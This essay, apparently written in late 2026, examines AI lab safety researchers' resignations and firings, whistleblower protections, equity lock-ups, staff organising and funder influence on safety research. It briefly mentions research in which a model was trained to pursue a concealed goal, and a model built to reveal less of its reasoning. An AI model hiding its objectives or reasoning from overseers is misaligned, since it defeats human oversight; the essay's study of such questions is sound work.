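Mrinank Sharma, who led a research team on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 and planned to study poetry. In a public letter he warned that the world was "in peril" from AI and several other crises, and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He didn't accuse Anthropic of any specific failure, so the letter is weak evidence of whether he was free to do so.

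Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI the same week over its decision to put ads in ChatGPT. In an essay for the New York Times, she argued that people had told the chatbot their most private worries and that a company dependent on advertising would be tempted to exploit them. OpenAI said that ads would not affect the chatbot's answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. Hitzig could give more detail than Sharma because her objection concerned a product decision that OpenAI had already announced.

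Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he was not a safety researcher. He wrote in a post that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives", as quoted in Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

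He had been at Anthropic for four months, and his first shares would have vested two months later. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. If his grant matched the one in the vesting example, staying those two months would have given him shares worth $87,500 at the original price (6/48 of $700,000), but nobody has published the size of his actual grant. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he was criticising a company whose success would make him richer.

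Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he was afraid it would. An employee can make a prediction like this without revealing anything confidential, and it is harder for the company to refute than a specific allegation.

Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (3 October 2026) reports that David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, resigned the previous week. It also mentions his essay in The Atlantic, which criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism".

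### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all recently and publicly expressed alarm about AI. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes a post from 11 September in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

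The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article that ran in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, a technology news site reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

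The researchers say that OpenAI gave them different reasons and put nothing in writing:

- Korbak was told that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and wrote that "talking to METR was my job".
- Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.
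- Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, she said that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that she told the executive within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

All three deny leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to the news site.

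OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, but did not describe the further breach. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved way to communicate, but that its use was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself.

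The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs. Anthropic's agreement to give METR "employee-like access" excludes model architectures, for fear of leaks. An employer may also have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private. But a company that wanted to remove three persistent critics could have said the same things.

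OpenAI's record also makes people suspicious. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that in April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that he had earlier annoyed managers with a memo to the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns were why it dismissed him. Aschenbrenner did know what he was accused of, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thinks the experience with him may have made OpenAI more reluctant to give reasons for dismissals in 2026.

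Whatever the real reason, the remaining staff can't tell which conversations might get them fired. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. In their open letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Writing these rules would take it little effort. An independent reviewer could also check whether OpenAI has dismissed other people who sent disappearing messages to outsiders but never criticised the company.

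### What whistleblower law protects

American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so an employee who speaks up needs a specific law that forbids retaliation. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", but only by government employees. Most protections for private employees cover particular kinds of lawbreaking, so an engineer who warns that a legal product could kill people may have no protection.

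California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents at companies that train frontier models. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The largest developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that the danger must reach a catastrophic threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

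Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover more people and lower-level risks. It would protect staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger is legal, and would prevent companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says it would also cover independent contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues describe that as an improvement in a later version. The bill offers whistleblowers no financial reward.

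| Disclosure | SB 53 | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells the attorney general that a model could help to kill hundreds of people | Protected | Protected |
| The same researcher reports a smaller danger that breaks no law | Unprotected | Protected if substantial and specific |
| A pretraining researcher with no safety duties makes the first report | Probably unprotected | Protected |
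| Any employee tells a journalist, a safety non-profit or the public | Unprotected | Unprotected |

Coxon's public warning falls in the last row. Any disclosure to Greenblatt would too, however dangerous the design. The three researchers' objections inside OpenAI might qualify under SB 53 if they concerned a specific catastrophic danger. The researchers would have to show that raising the danger contributed to their dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to prove, to a high standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

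New York law protects employees who report some dangers even when no law has been broken. British law, which covers staff in London, protects disclosures about health and safety risks, but it protects people who go to the press only in limited circumstances.

The federal bill is unlikely to pass this year. Grassley tried to fast-track it in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but on 17 November The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that bill's future as uncertain. If the federal bill hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January, it must start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The proposal has support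 in both parties, so somebody will probably reintroduce it.

Congress could also weaken California's law, SB 53. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. Employees would need to check whether the federal laws covered at least the same disclosures as SB 53.

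Even a good law helps only people who can prove why they lost their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Few employees will risk a dispute like that for the chance of winning it years later.

### Whether Anthropic's listing frees its staff

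Many Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027 because of a lock-up, a restriction that stops insiders from selling large numbers of shares just after a listing. Lock-ups normally apply to former employees too, so staying at the company doesn't bring the money any sooner. But the lock-up does keep people there if they can't afford to leave until they sell their shares.

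Once the lock-up ends, the effect will depend on how much of each person's grant has vested. Suppose someone received $700,000 of shares at the February 2026 price of $25.91, vesting over 48 months, and the price is $83 in April 2027. The grant would be worth $2.24 million:

- vested after 14 months and saleable: 14/48 × $2.24 million = about $654,000
- lost by resigning: 34/48 × $2.24 million = about $1.59 million

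Before tax, the $654,000 would cover 18 years of living costs at $3,000 a month. This person could afford to become an independent researcher now, but would give up about $46,700 a month by leaving. A colleague whose shares had all vested would have much less reason to stay, unless Anthropic had since granted them more, as technology companies often do.

After the listing, therefore, employees no longer need to stay for the money, at least if they have a lot of vested shares, but greed or a plan to give the money away may be as strong a reason to stay as ever. Someone who intends to donate $1.59 million to safety research could sincerely decide that staying at Anthropic for another three years would do more good than resigning.

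Owning shares also affects how freely people speak. If an employee's criticism lowered the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 1%, shareholders would lose $15 billion, and some of that money would belong to the critic's colleagues. Employees who know about a serious undisclosed safety problem can't lawfully sell their shares before the public learns of it, so the people with the most to reveal may have to hold theirs the longest. Selling would at least remove the conflict of interest that Coxon said he had escaped.

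Employees of listed companies have additional whistleblower protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers those who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. If Anthropic told investors that it had completed a safety test when it hadn't, an employee who reported this would now have a much better claim to protection. But if a company took a dangerous risk and disclosed it to investors, it would not be committing fraud, so the law would not protect an employee who reported the risk.

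### Organising among staff

An employee who resigns alone gives up a great deal and does the company very little harm, but employees have more power when they act together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. Those employees were also protecting their own wealth, because a sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion was in progress. If they campaigned to slow the company down, they would be putting that wealth at risk.

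In July 2026, staff at several AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*. Wang, who signed, later put the total at 1,386 people and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of everyone at frontier AI companies. Her guess implies a total workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000:

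- if 10% signed: 1,386 ÷ 0.10 = 13,860
- if 8% signed: 1,386 ÷ 0.08 = 17,325

That is plausible, given Glass.ai's count of more than 11,000 employees at four of the companies. It would be a remarkable share of any industry's employees to publicly ask for government help in slowing their own work. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, so his staff needed little courage to sign. The letter was also addressed to the government, and signers did not have to threaten to stop working.

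Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. The coalition wants to put pressure on employers directly by helping workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Mishkin told people considering leaving to also ask how to use their "leverage in staying".

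American labour law protects most employees who act together over their own pay and conditions, even without a union. Managers generally lack this protection, and it is doubtful whether a model's danger to the public counts as a working condition. Employees who share confidential test results within a group drawn from several companies could be dismissed.

The group has not yet shown that it can change a company's decision. In the week after Coxon resigned, employees urged executives to pause development, Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. The employees may have influenced both men, but the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed the industry, and Amodei had been calling for caution for years. The evidence would be stronger if staff refused to work on a model and the company delayed it for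 that reason, even though management wanted to go ahead.

### What public departures can tell us

People who resign in public attract attention, while those who keep quiet are invisible. Suppose that 10 of a company's 1,000 employees resign in protest over a year. This could happen in at least two ways:

- 100 employees have serious concerns, and 10% of them resign: 100 × 0.10 = 10
- 500 employees have serious concerns, and 2% of them resign: 500 × 0.02 = 10

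In the first company, 90 worried people remain, compared with 490 in the second, which could mean that the second company's shares and contracts make it much harder to leave. The number of resignations is the same in both, so we can't use it to tell the companies apart.

Many who stay may agree with the company, but some share the critics' fears. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He has kept his job. Julie Steele at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind also spoke out that week while employed there.

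These statements show that unvested shares don't silence everybody, but most of them are about the danger of AI in general, which the companies' own chief executives also talk about. Management already tolerates employees saying that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. An employee would take a much bigger risk by saying that the company skipped a particular test. We should judge freedom to speak by how often employees make specific claims like this about their company and what happens to them afterwards.

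An anonymous survey by an outside body would be a good start. It could ask employees whether they have kept a safety concern to themselves in the past year, and why. Fear of losing shares, fear of dismissal and a belief that speaking would do no good would each need a different remedy. Staff would have to trust that their employer couldn't identify them, which may be difficult in a team of 15.

Anthropic's lock-up offers another test. If money is keeping people at the company, departures should rise after spring 2027, mainly among employees who have vested shares to sell and few still to vest. Researchers could compare them with newer colleagues, for whom the listing changes much less. Some newly rich employees would leave anyway, to retire or start companies, so researchers should also record where people go and whether they start criticising Anthropic. If many people made specific criticisms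 soon after selling their shares, that would be good evidence that the shares had kept them quiet.

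## Checking whether funders and employers steer what is studied

A researcher who could afford to resign and wasn't afraid to speak might still spend a career on questions that a funder or employer preferred. Some of this influence is unavoidable, because a donor with $10 million has to choose between proposals, and a company may reasonably want its staff to study its own models. The influence becomes a problem when it serves the funder's or employer's interests at the expense of safety, or when all funders and employers avoid the same question.

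### Four routes and the traces they leave

Funders and employers can choose topics, choose people or hold back results. Researchers can also adjust their plans to fit what they expect a funder to want.

| Route | Trace to look for | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing topics | Grantees' papers move towards a topic after the funder announces it, and similar researchers' papers don't | The funder picked people who were about to change topic anyway |
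| Choosing people | Individuals keep their topics, but those with favoured topics stay in the field and others leave | The people who left were less productive |
| Holding back results | Studies that staff began or presented internally never appear, or appear late and without the awkward parts | The work was poor, or publishing it would have helped attackers |
| Anticipating the funder | One researcher proposes different projects to different funders | The researcher has several interests and sends each to the likeliest funder |

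Publications and lists of grants can reveal the first two routes. Finding withheld results usually requires a leak or an internal record, and finding anticipation requires unsuccessful applications and early drafts, which funders rarely share.

Suppose a funder announces that it wants evaluations, which test what a model can do or is inclined to do. Beforehand, evaluations make up 20% of its grantees' papers and 20% of papers by similar researchers with other funders. Two years later the shares are 50% and 35%:

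- change among grantees: 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points
- change among the others: 35 − 20 = 15 percentage points
- change the funder may have caused: 30 − 15 = 15 percentage points

Even the 15 points could be too low. If the other researchers also moved towards evaluations because they hoped for a grant, the funder's influence on them would look like a general trend in the comparison.

### What donors and companies pay for

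*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), by a forum user called 22tom, found that 68% of Open Philanthropy's funding for technical safety research so far that year had gone to evaluations and benchmarks. That was about $19 million of the roughly $28 million 22tom found in Open Philanthropy's database.

Open Philanthropy had invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents in November 2023, so the 68% largely reflects what it asked for. The figure shows that the funder chose a topic, but not what the grantees would have studied otherwise. It is also a poor guide to later years, because in February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 research areas and expected to spend about $40 million on them.

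For companies, papers are the best available record. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by approach and asked whether each approach would help a company's reputation, its products or its dealings with regulators. They found few or no papers in three areas where they also expected companies to have little incentive to do more:

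- multi-agent safety, which concerns what happens when AI systems interact
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it
- safety by design, which means building systems so that their safety can be shown from the start

The forecast was wrong about at least one of these. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic built a clear example of a model organism by training a model to pursue a concealed goal, then challenged teams to discover it. Google DeepMind has also helped pay outsiders to study multi-agent safety, joining Schmidt Sciences and other funders in a call worth up to $10 million that closed in August 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. A company's neglect of a topic in one period evidently doesn't prove a lasting reluctance to study it.

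*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) compared safety and reliability research from five companies and six American universities, using 1,178 papers selected from 9,439 on generative AI. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The study also found little research on persuasive or addictive features, misinformation and copyright.

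Some of those neglected subjects could embarrass a company or help someone sue it, so commercial interest is a plausible explanation. But the companies also employ people for their skill in training models, and those people may prefer to work on alignment. A paper count can't separate these explanations or distinguish unpublished research from research nobody did.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants shifted heavily toward one topic this year, the same year it gained a new donor, Moskovitz. The fund expected its Freedom Track, which supports work on avoiding concentrations of authority, to receive $2–4 million of a $14–28 million round, or about 14%. The track received $31.2 million of $63.1 million, or 49%. Moskovitz supplied nearly half of the total. His money may have gone mostly to this track, but better applications or different evaluators could also explain the shift. The fund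 could settle this by publishing how much each donor gave to each track.

### Who judges proposals and who gets trained

The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on outside evaluators, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names nine of the twelve who advised Tallinn that year. Two of the six on the main track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, which wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. An applicant who thinks a halt would be a mistake might reasonably expect a harder time from them than from two Anthropic employees, even if all four tried to be fair.

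The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants Tallinn's priorities before they apply. This saves people from writing hopeless proposals, but also makes it easy to tailor a proposal to those priorities. For example, someone who wants to study the theory of goal-directed systems can describe the project as a step towards an off switch. This does no harm if only the description changes, but if the researcher then has to build an off switch, the funder has changed the research.

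Training programmes extend a donor's influence to employers it doesn't fund. *2025 Letter from the CEO* lists MATS among Coefficient Giving's successes and reports that former fellows make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. MATS and its mentors select those people and introduce them to particular research questions. A government institute that has received no money from Coefficient may therefore employ people who learned the field through a programme Coefficient paid for.

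To detect whether selection narrows the research, researchers could follow everyone who reached the last stage of MATS selection, including those MATS turned down. If rejected finalists with unusual topics leave the field more often than rejected finalists with fashionable ones, selection is narrowing the research, even if no fellow had to change topic.

### Withheld and altered papers

The best-known cases of interference come from employers, who usually have to approve a paper before it is published. *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, a Reuters investigation (Dave and Dastin, 2020), described an extra review that Google had introduced for sensitive topics. A manager asked researchers to take a positive tone in a paper on content recommendation systems. They then removed every reference to Google's products, including a draft's mention of YouTube, and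 readers of the published version could not have known this.

Heikkilä and Morris (2025) reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (Financial Times) that Google DeepMind had begun delaying important papers on generative AI by six months. One employee said the company had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might seem hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security weaknesses and said it routinely published them after warning the affected company.

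The Google case is stronger evidence because Reuters saw internal documents. But it concerned recommendation systems rather than alignment, and neither article shows how often such cases occur. Outsiders might not be able to tell whether a company had suppressed one safety paper or 50.

Informal pressure is even harder to document. Zvi claims in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage current staff from discussing the risk of human extinction, mainly through workplace culture but sometimes by refusing permission, especially at Anthropic. He was explaining why Palisade Research's recent set of interviews included more former employees than current ones. His explanation is plausible, but people who have resigned over AI risk are also more likely to want to talk about it.

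Companies could make withheld results easier to detect by registering important safety tests before running them, with a date by which they would publish the result or explain why not. An outside body could hold the register privately if publishing the details would be dangerous. Without a register, the closest substitute is to compare a company's tests of its own model with an independent institute's tests of the same model.

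### Whether Anthropic's wealth could protect Anthropic

Some people in effective altruism worry about what will happen when Anthropic's shareholders become the main donors to groups that scrutinise Anthropic. They argue that this could do harm even if everyone involved is honest. Employees who believe in the company's approach would fund work that fits it, such as evaluations that inform its safety policy. Groups that want to stop or legally restrict frontier development would receive less and grow more slowly. After several years, the larger groups would be unable to oppose the company without risking their funding. On this view, losing the ability to object is itself a harm, even while Anthropic behaves well.

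The more an organisation depends on one group of donors, the less time it has to replace them if they stop giving. Suppose an organisation spends $10 million a year, just covers its costs and has $5 million in reserve. If donors who own Anthropic shares supply $7 million of its income and stop after a critical report, the reserve lasts about eight and a half months (5 ÷ 7 of a year). If they supply $2 million, it lasts two and a half years, which is long enough to find other donors.

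The field has several rich donors, which protects its independence most when their wealth comes from different sources. The OpenAI Foundation could pay for criticism of Anthropic, for example, but its fortune is in OpenAI shares, and a law that slowed every frontier company would reduce the value of both companies. A second donor with AI wealth therefore protects criticism of one company better than it protects research that supports restricting all of them. Governments and donors with money from other industries are more useful for supporting that research.

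Another reply is that some shareholders disagree with the company. Shapira's *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* describes Tallinn as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and says he led its first major funding round. Yet Tallinn funds work on speed limits for training, liability laws, committees that could veto the release of a model, and global off switches. His donations are evidence against the view that owning shares always makes a donor protect the company. But he was well known for worrying about AI long before he invested, and Anthropic's founders have pledged so much more than he gives that their preferences could easily outweigh his.

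Defenders can also cite criticism that funded groups have already published. In May 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out on LessWrong that Anthropic had quietly weakened a security standard shortly before announcing that it met the standard. The weaker version no longer covered theft of a model by some employees with access to the systems that run it. Coefficient, Redwood's main donor, has since promised Redwood another large grant.

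That is good evidence about Coefficient, but Coefficient's money has come mostly from Facebook, so it doesn't show how a group would behave if Anthropic's employees provided most of its funding. A better test will be possible once those employees can sell their shares. Researchers could record which organisations have recommended binding limits on AI companies, then compare how much they and similar organisations receive from Anthropic's shareholders and from other donors. If only the shareholders give less to the organisations that recommended limits, the worry is justified.

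### Testing the safeguards

By default, Coefficient gives its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) to avoid profiting when a policy it funds helps a company it has invested in. According to AMF, Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

The safeguard is weaker if the shares replace money that Coefficient would have given AMF anyway. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a $212 million grant to AMF, and the charity evaluator GiveWell added $64 million. If AMF later sold $100 million of donated shares and Coefficient cut its next cash grant by the same amount in response, Coefficient would have $100 million more for other causes, just as if it had sold the shares itself. It would gain nothing from a rise in the share price if it left its grants unchanged. Coefficient could remove the doubt by setting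 its cash grants to AMF without regard to the value of the shares, and by publishing any exceptions to the default.

The policy also doesn't cover the people who give through Coefficient. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives and predicts that it will be one of the two main channels for donations from the new AI fortunes. In the same article, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said of companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He may well mean it, but Coefficient will have more to lose by acting on that view if Anthropic's executives become major donors. Coefficient also has a personal tie to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

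The Astralis Foundation has a stricter rule. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. It pools gifts from more than a dozen donors in several countries and says that none of them dominates. This directly addresses the risk that a critic could come to depend on a few Anthropic employees for funding. Astralis is now considering whether to fund oversight of AI companies.

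A rule that excludes donations from AI company employees may still allow them from investors and former staff. A venture capitalist with a large stake in Anthropic has at least as much to lose from regulation as a junior engineer there. Astralis could close this gap by asking donors how much of their wealth is in AI shares, and could let an auditor check the answers if donors wanted privacy. Another drawback is that the rule excludes what may soon be the largest source of safety funding. Astralis hoped to raise and distribute about $100 million in 2026, so it can operate at a useful scale without that money.

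Having an outside body run a fund is another possible safeguard, but the arrangement can end. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, at first ran the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies helped to pay for. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says that Meridian decided in 2025 to close. The Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has managed the fund since then and plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks. The companies' own association now chooses the topics, though nobody has shown that the change biased a grant.

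### The grant that the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew

On 30 September 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a grant to John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who had argued in 2023 that the field was short of money. Three days later it publicly withdrew the recommendation, saying it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Its donors would not pay the rest of the grant, though Wentworth had already received a smaller, faster award.

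Wentworth published a response on 8 October called *On Kink & Status in the Rationalist Community*. Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?* discusses the withdrawal alongside a controversy over the sexual culture of the rationalists, an online community with close ties to AI safety. The objection therefore seems to have been to what Wentworth said about that culture, not to his research.

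A private donor may decline to support someone whose views it finds repellent, and the fund was more open than a funder that quietly rejects the next application. But evaluators had judged the research worth funding, and the research had not changed three days later. Other applicants now have a reason to be careful about what they post on any subject, and that caution would not be visible in their papers. The grant record is also incomplete, because the fund removed Wentworth from its list of recommendations. Anyone studying such cases would need to save copies of the lists as funders publish them.

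In the same round, Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, said it doesn't want to work with people who spread calls for violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". Few people would object to the rule about violence, but the other leaves much more to judgement, since a blunt campaign against an AI company could be both accurate and inflammatory.

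The organisation asked nine outside bodies for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grant proposals. It has named four of the nine bodies, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI. None of the nine has a veto, and their knowledge of the field should help. However, research organisations may be judging groups that compete with them for money or attention, so the organisation should at least publish who had to withdraw from which decision.

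### Evidence from medicine

Medicine has much better data on sponsorship because thousands of trials have tested similar questions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. At that second ratio, if 60 of 100 other studies reached favourable conclusions, about 80 of 100 sponsored studies would.

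The usual measures of a trial's quality didn't explain the gap. A sponsor can run a careful trial and still get a favorable result by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by publishing only its successful trials. Similarly, an AI company could run a sound evaluation for a danger its model was unlikely to pose.

Sponsors affect the choice of questions too. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) reviewed 36 studies for *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*. In the 19 that compared topics by sponsor, industry tended to favour research on things it could sell. Seven others used internal company documents to describe how industries had promoted research that supported their legal and political positions.

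These results apply most directly when an AI company tests its own model and wants to release it. They apply less well to a theorist living on a donation from an Anthropic engineer, because the theorist isn't judging a product and the donor may never read the paper. Drug sponsors also often help design the trial, while individual donors rarely help design the research they fund. Although the factor of 1.34 shouldn't be applied to AI safety, we can't assume that honest researchers are immune to bias from their funders or employers.

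### Longer grants and freedom to fail

How long a grant lasts affects how often a researcher has to please the funder. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 American life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 scientists who had won similar early-career prizes but relied mainly on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Hughes institute funds people for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. Typical NIH grants were shorter and tied to a detailed project.

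The economists weighted the comparison group to resemble the Hughes scientists before their appointments. Once appointed, the Hughes scientists produced 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations than the comparison group did. They also produced 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect of people taking larger risks.

The study can't isolate the effect of the grant's length, because the Hughes scientists also got more money, prestige and feedback. The institute may also have spotted promise that the economists couldn't measure. The scientists all ran laboratories already, so the result is weak evidence about newcomers who need supervision. AI research also moves faster, and a five-year plan from 2021 would have needed drastic changes by 2023, though that is a reason to prefer flexible funding to a long grant for a fixed project.

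Independent safety researchers have often lived on grants of six months or a year. Someone on six-month grants needs nine renewals to work for five years. If each renewal has an 80% chance of success, only 13% of researchers would get all nine (0.8⁹ = 0.13). Most will sensibly propose work that can show results within months and that a funder already likes. A two-year grant with freedom to change topic would remove much of that pressure, but it would make the initial choice of people more important, because anyone the funder overlooked would wait longer for the next opening.

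Funders could test directly whether the terms of their grants steer AI safety research. They could take applicants they rated about equally and randomly assign each one either two years of flexible support or four six-month grants with a review before each renewal. They could then compare how often people in each group changed topic, published failures and criticised the funder or the companies its money came from.

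## Choosing and evaluating ways to widen access

A funder that wants to widen access to AI safety research has to find out which obstacle stops the people it hopes to reach. A higher stipend won't help someone who can't get a visa or whom nobody has time to supervise. The table lists eleven remedies, the obstacles they remove, and a likely way for each remedy to fail.

| Remedy | Barrier it removes | How it can fail |
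|---|---|---|
| Part-time and remote courses | Having to quit a job to study | Students finish without a mentor who can vouch for them |
| Paid fellowships | No income during training | Places go to people who would have entered anyway |
| Career transition grants | Living costs between jobs | The money runs out before a post appears |
| Multi-year personal funding | Constant renewals | Only people with a record can win it |
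| Training research managers | Supervisors' lack of time | The supervisor still has to make every research decision |
| Recruiting established professionals | A large pay cut and a junior post | Employers still prefer insiders |
| Regional centres | Distance from Berkeley and London | Graduates find no local jobs |
| Visa sponsorship | Immigration rules | The rules change, or the worker can't leave the sponsor |
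| University posts | Too few academic jobs | The contract ends after a year or two |
| Contracts with existing firms | Too few engineers | Nobody has time to direct them |
| New organisations | Too few jobs | Founders leave other safety teams without senior staff |

### Paying people while they train

Part-time online courses, such as BlueDot's, reach many people cheaply because students keep their jobs and nobody has to house them. They also help people find out whether they like the subject.

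OpenAI's new fellowship offers pay and a mentor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reports that the program runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and allows remote work, so fellows don't have to move. OpenAI doesn't ask for academic credentials but asks for letters of reference, which a self-taught applicant who knows no researchers may struggle to supply.

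Computing makes fellowships expensive. At the rates in Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*, four months of computing cost Anthropic about $60,000 per fellow, nearly as much as the stipend for fellows in the US. In early 2027, MATS will give each technical fellow a $19,200 stipend and up to $48,000 of computing. These figures exclude mentors' time.

Career transition grants suit people who can direct their own work. Halcyon Futures says it has supported 200 transitions, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Its maximum grant of $500,000 would cover the household costs of the engineer with two children for nearly six years. A grant that large might make sense for a senior person who plans to start an organisation, but a graduate who needs a supervisor would do better with a smaller grant and a place on an existing team.

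Multi-year funding mostly goes to people who already have research jobs. Schmidt Sciences gave more than $18 million over three years to 28 researchers in the 2025 round of AI2050, a programme that covers much more than safety. That is about $214,000 per person per year. Both recipients named in Harvard's *Schmidt Sciences awards Early Career Fellowships to Albergo, Weber* were, or were about to become, assistant professors. The Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowship reached people earlier in their careers, but the institute has paused the programme while reassessing it.

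### Bringing in experienced people

In August 2026 MATS announced a Residency for experienced researchers, including people from other fields. It lasts 6 to 24 months and pays $155,000 to $285,000, depending on experience, location and the type of Residency. Residents can also get help with a visa and up to $25,000 towards relocation, which covers a partner and children.

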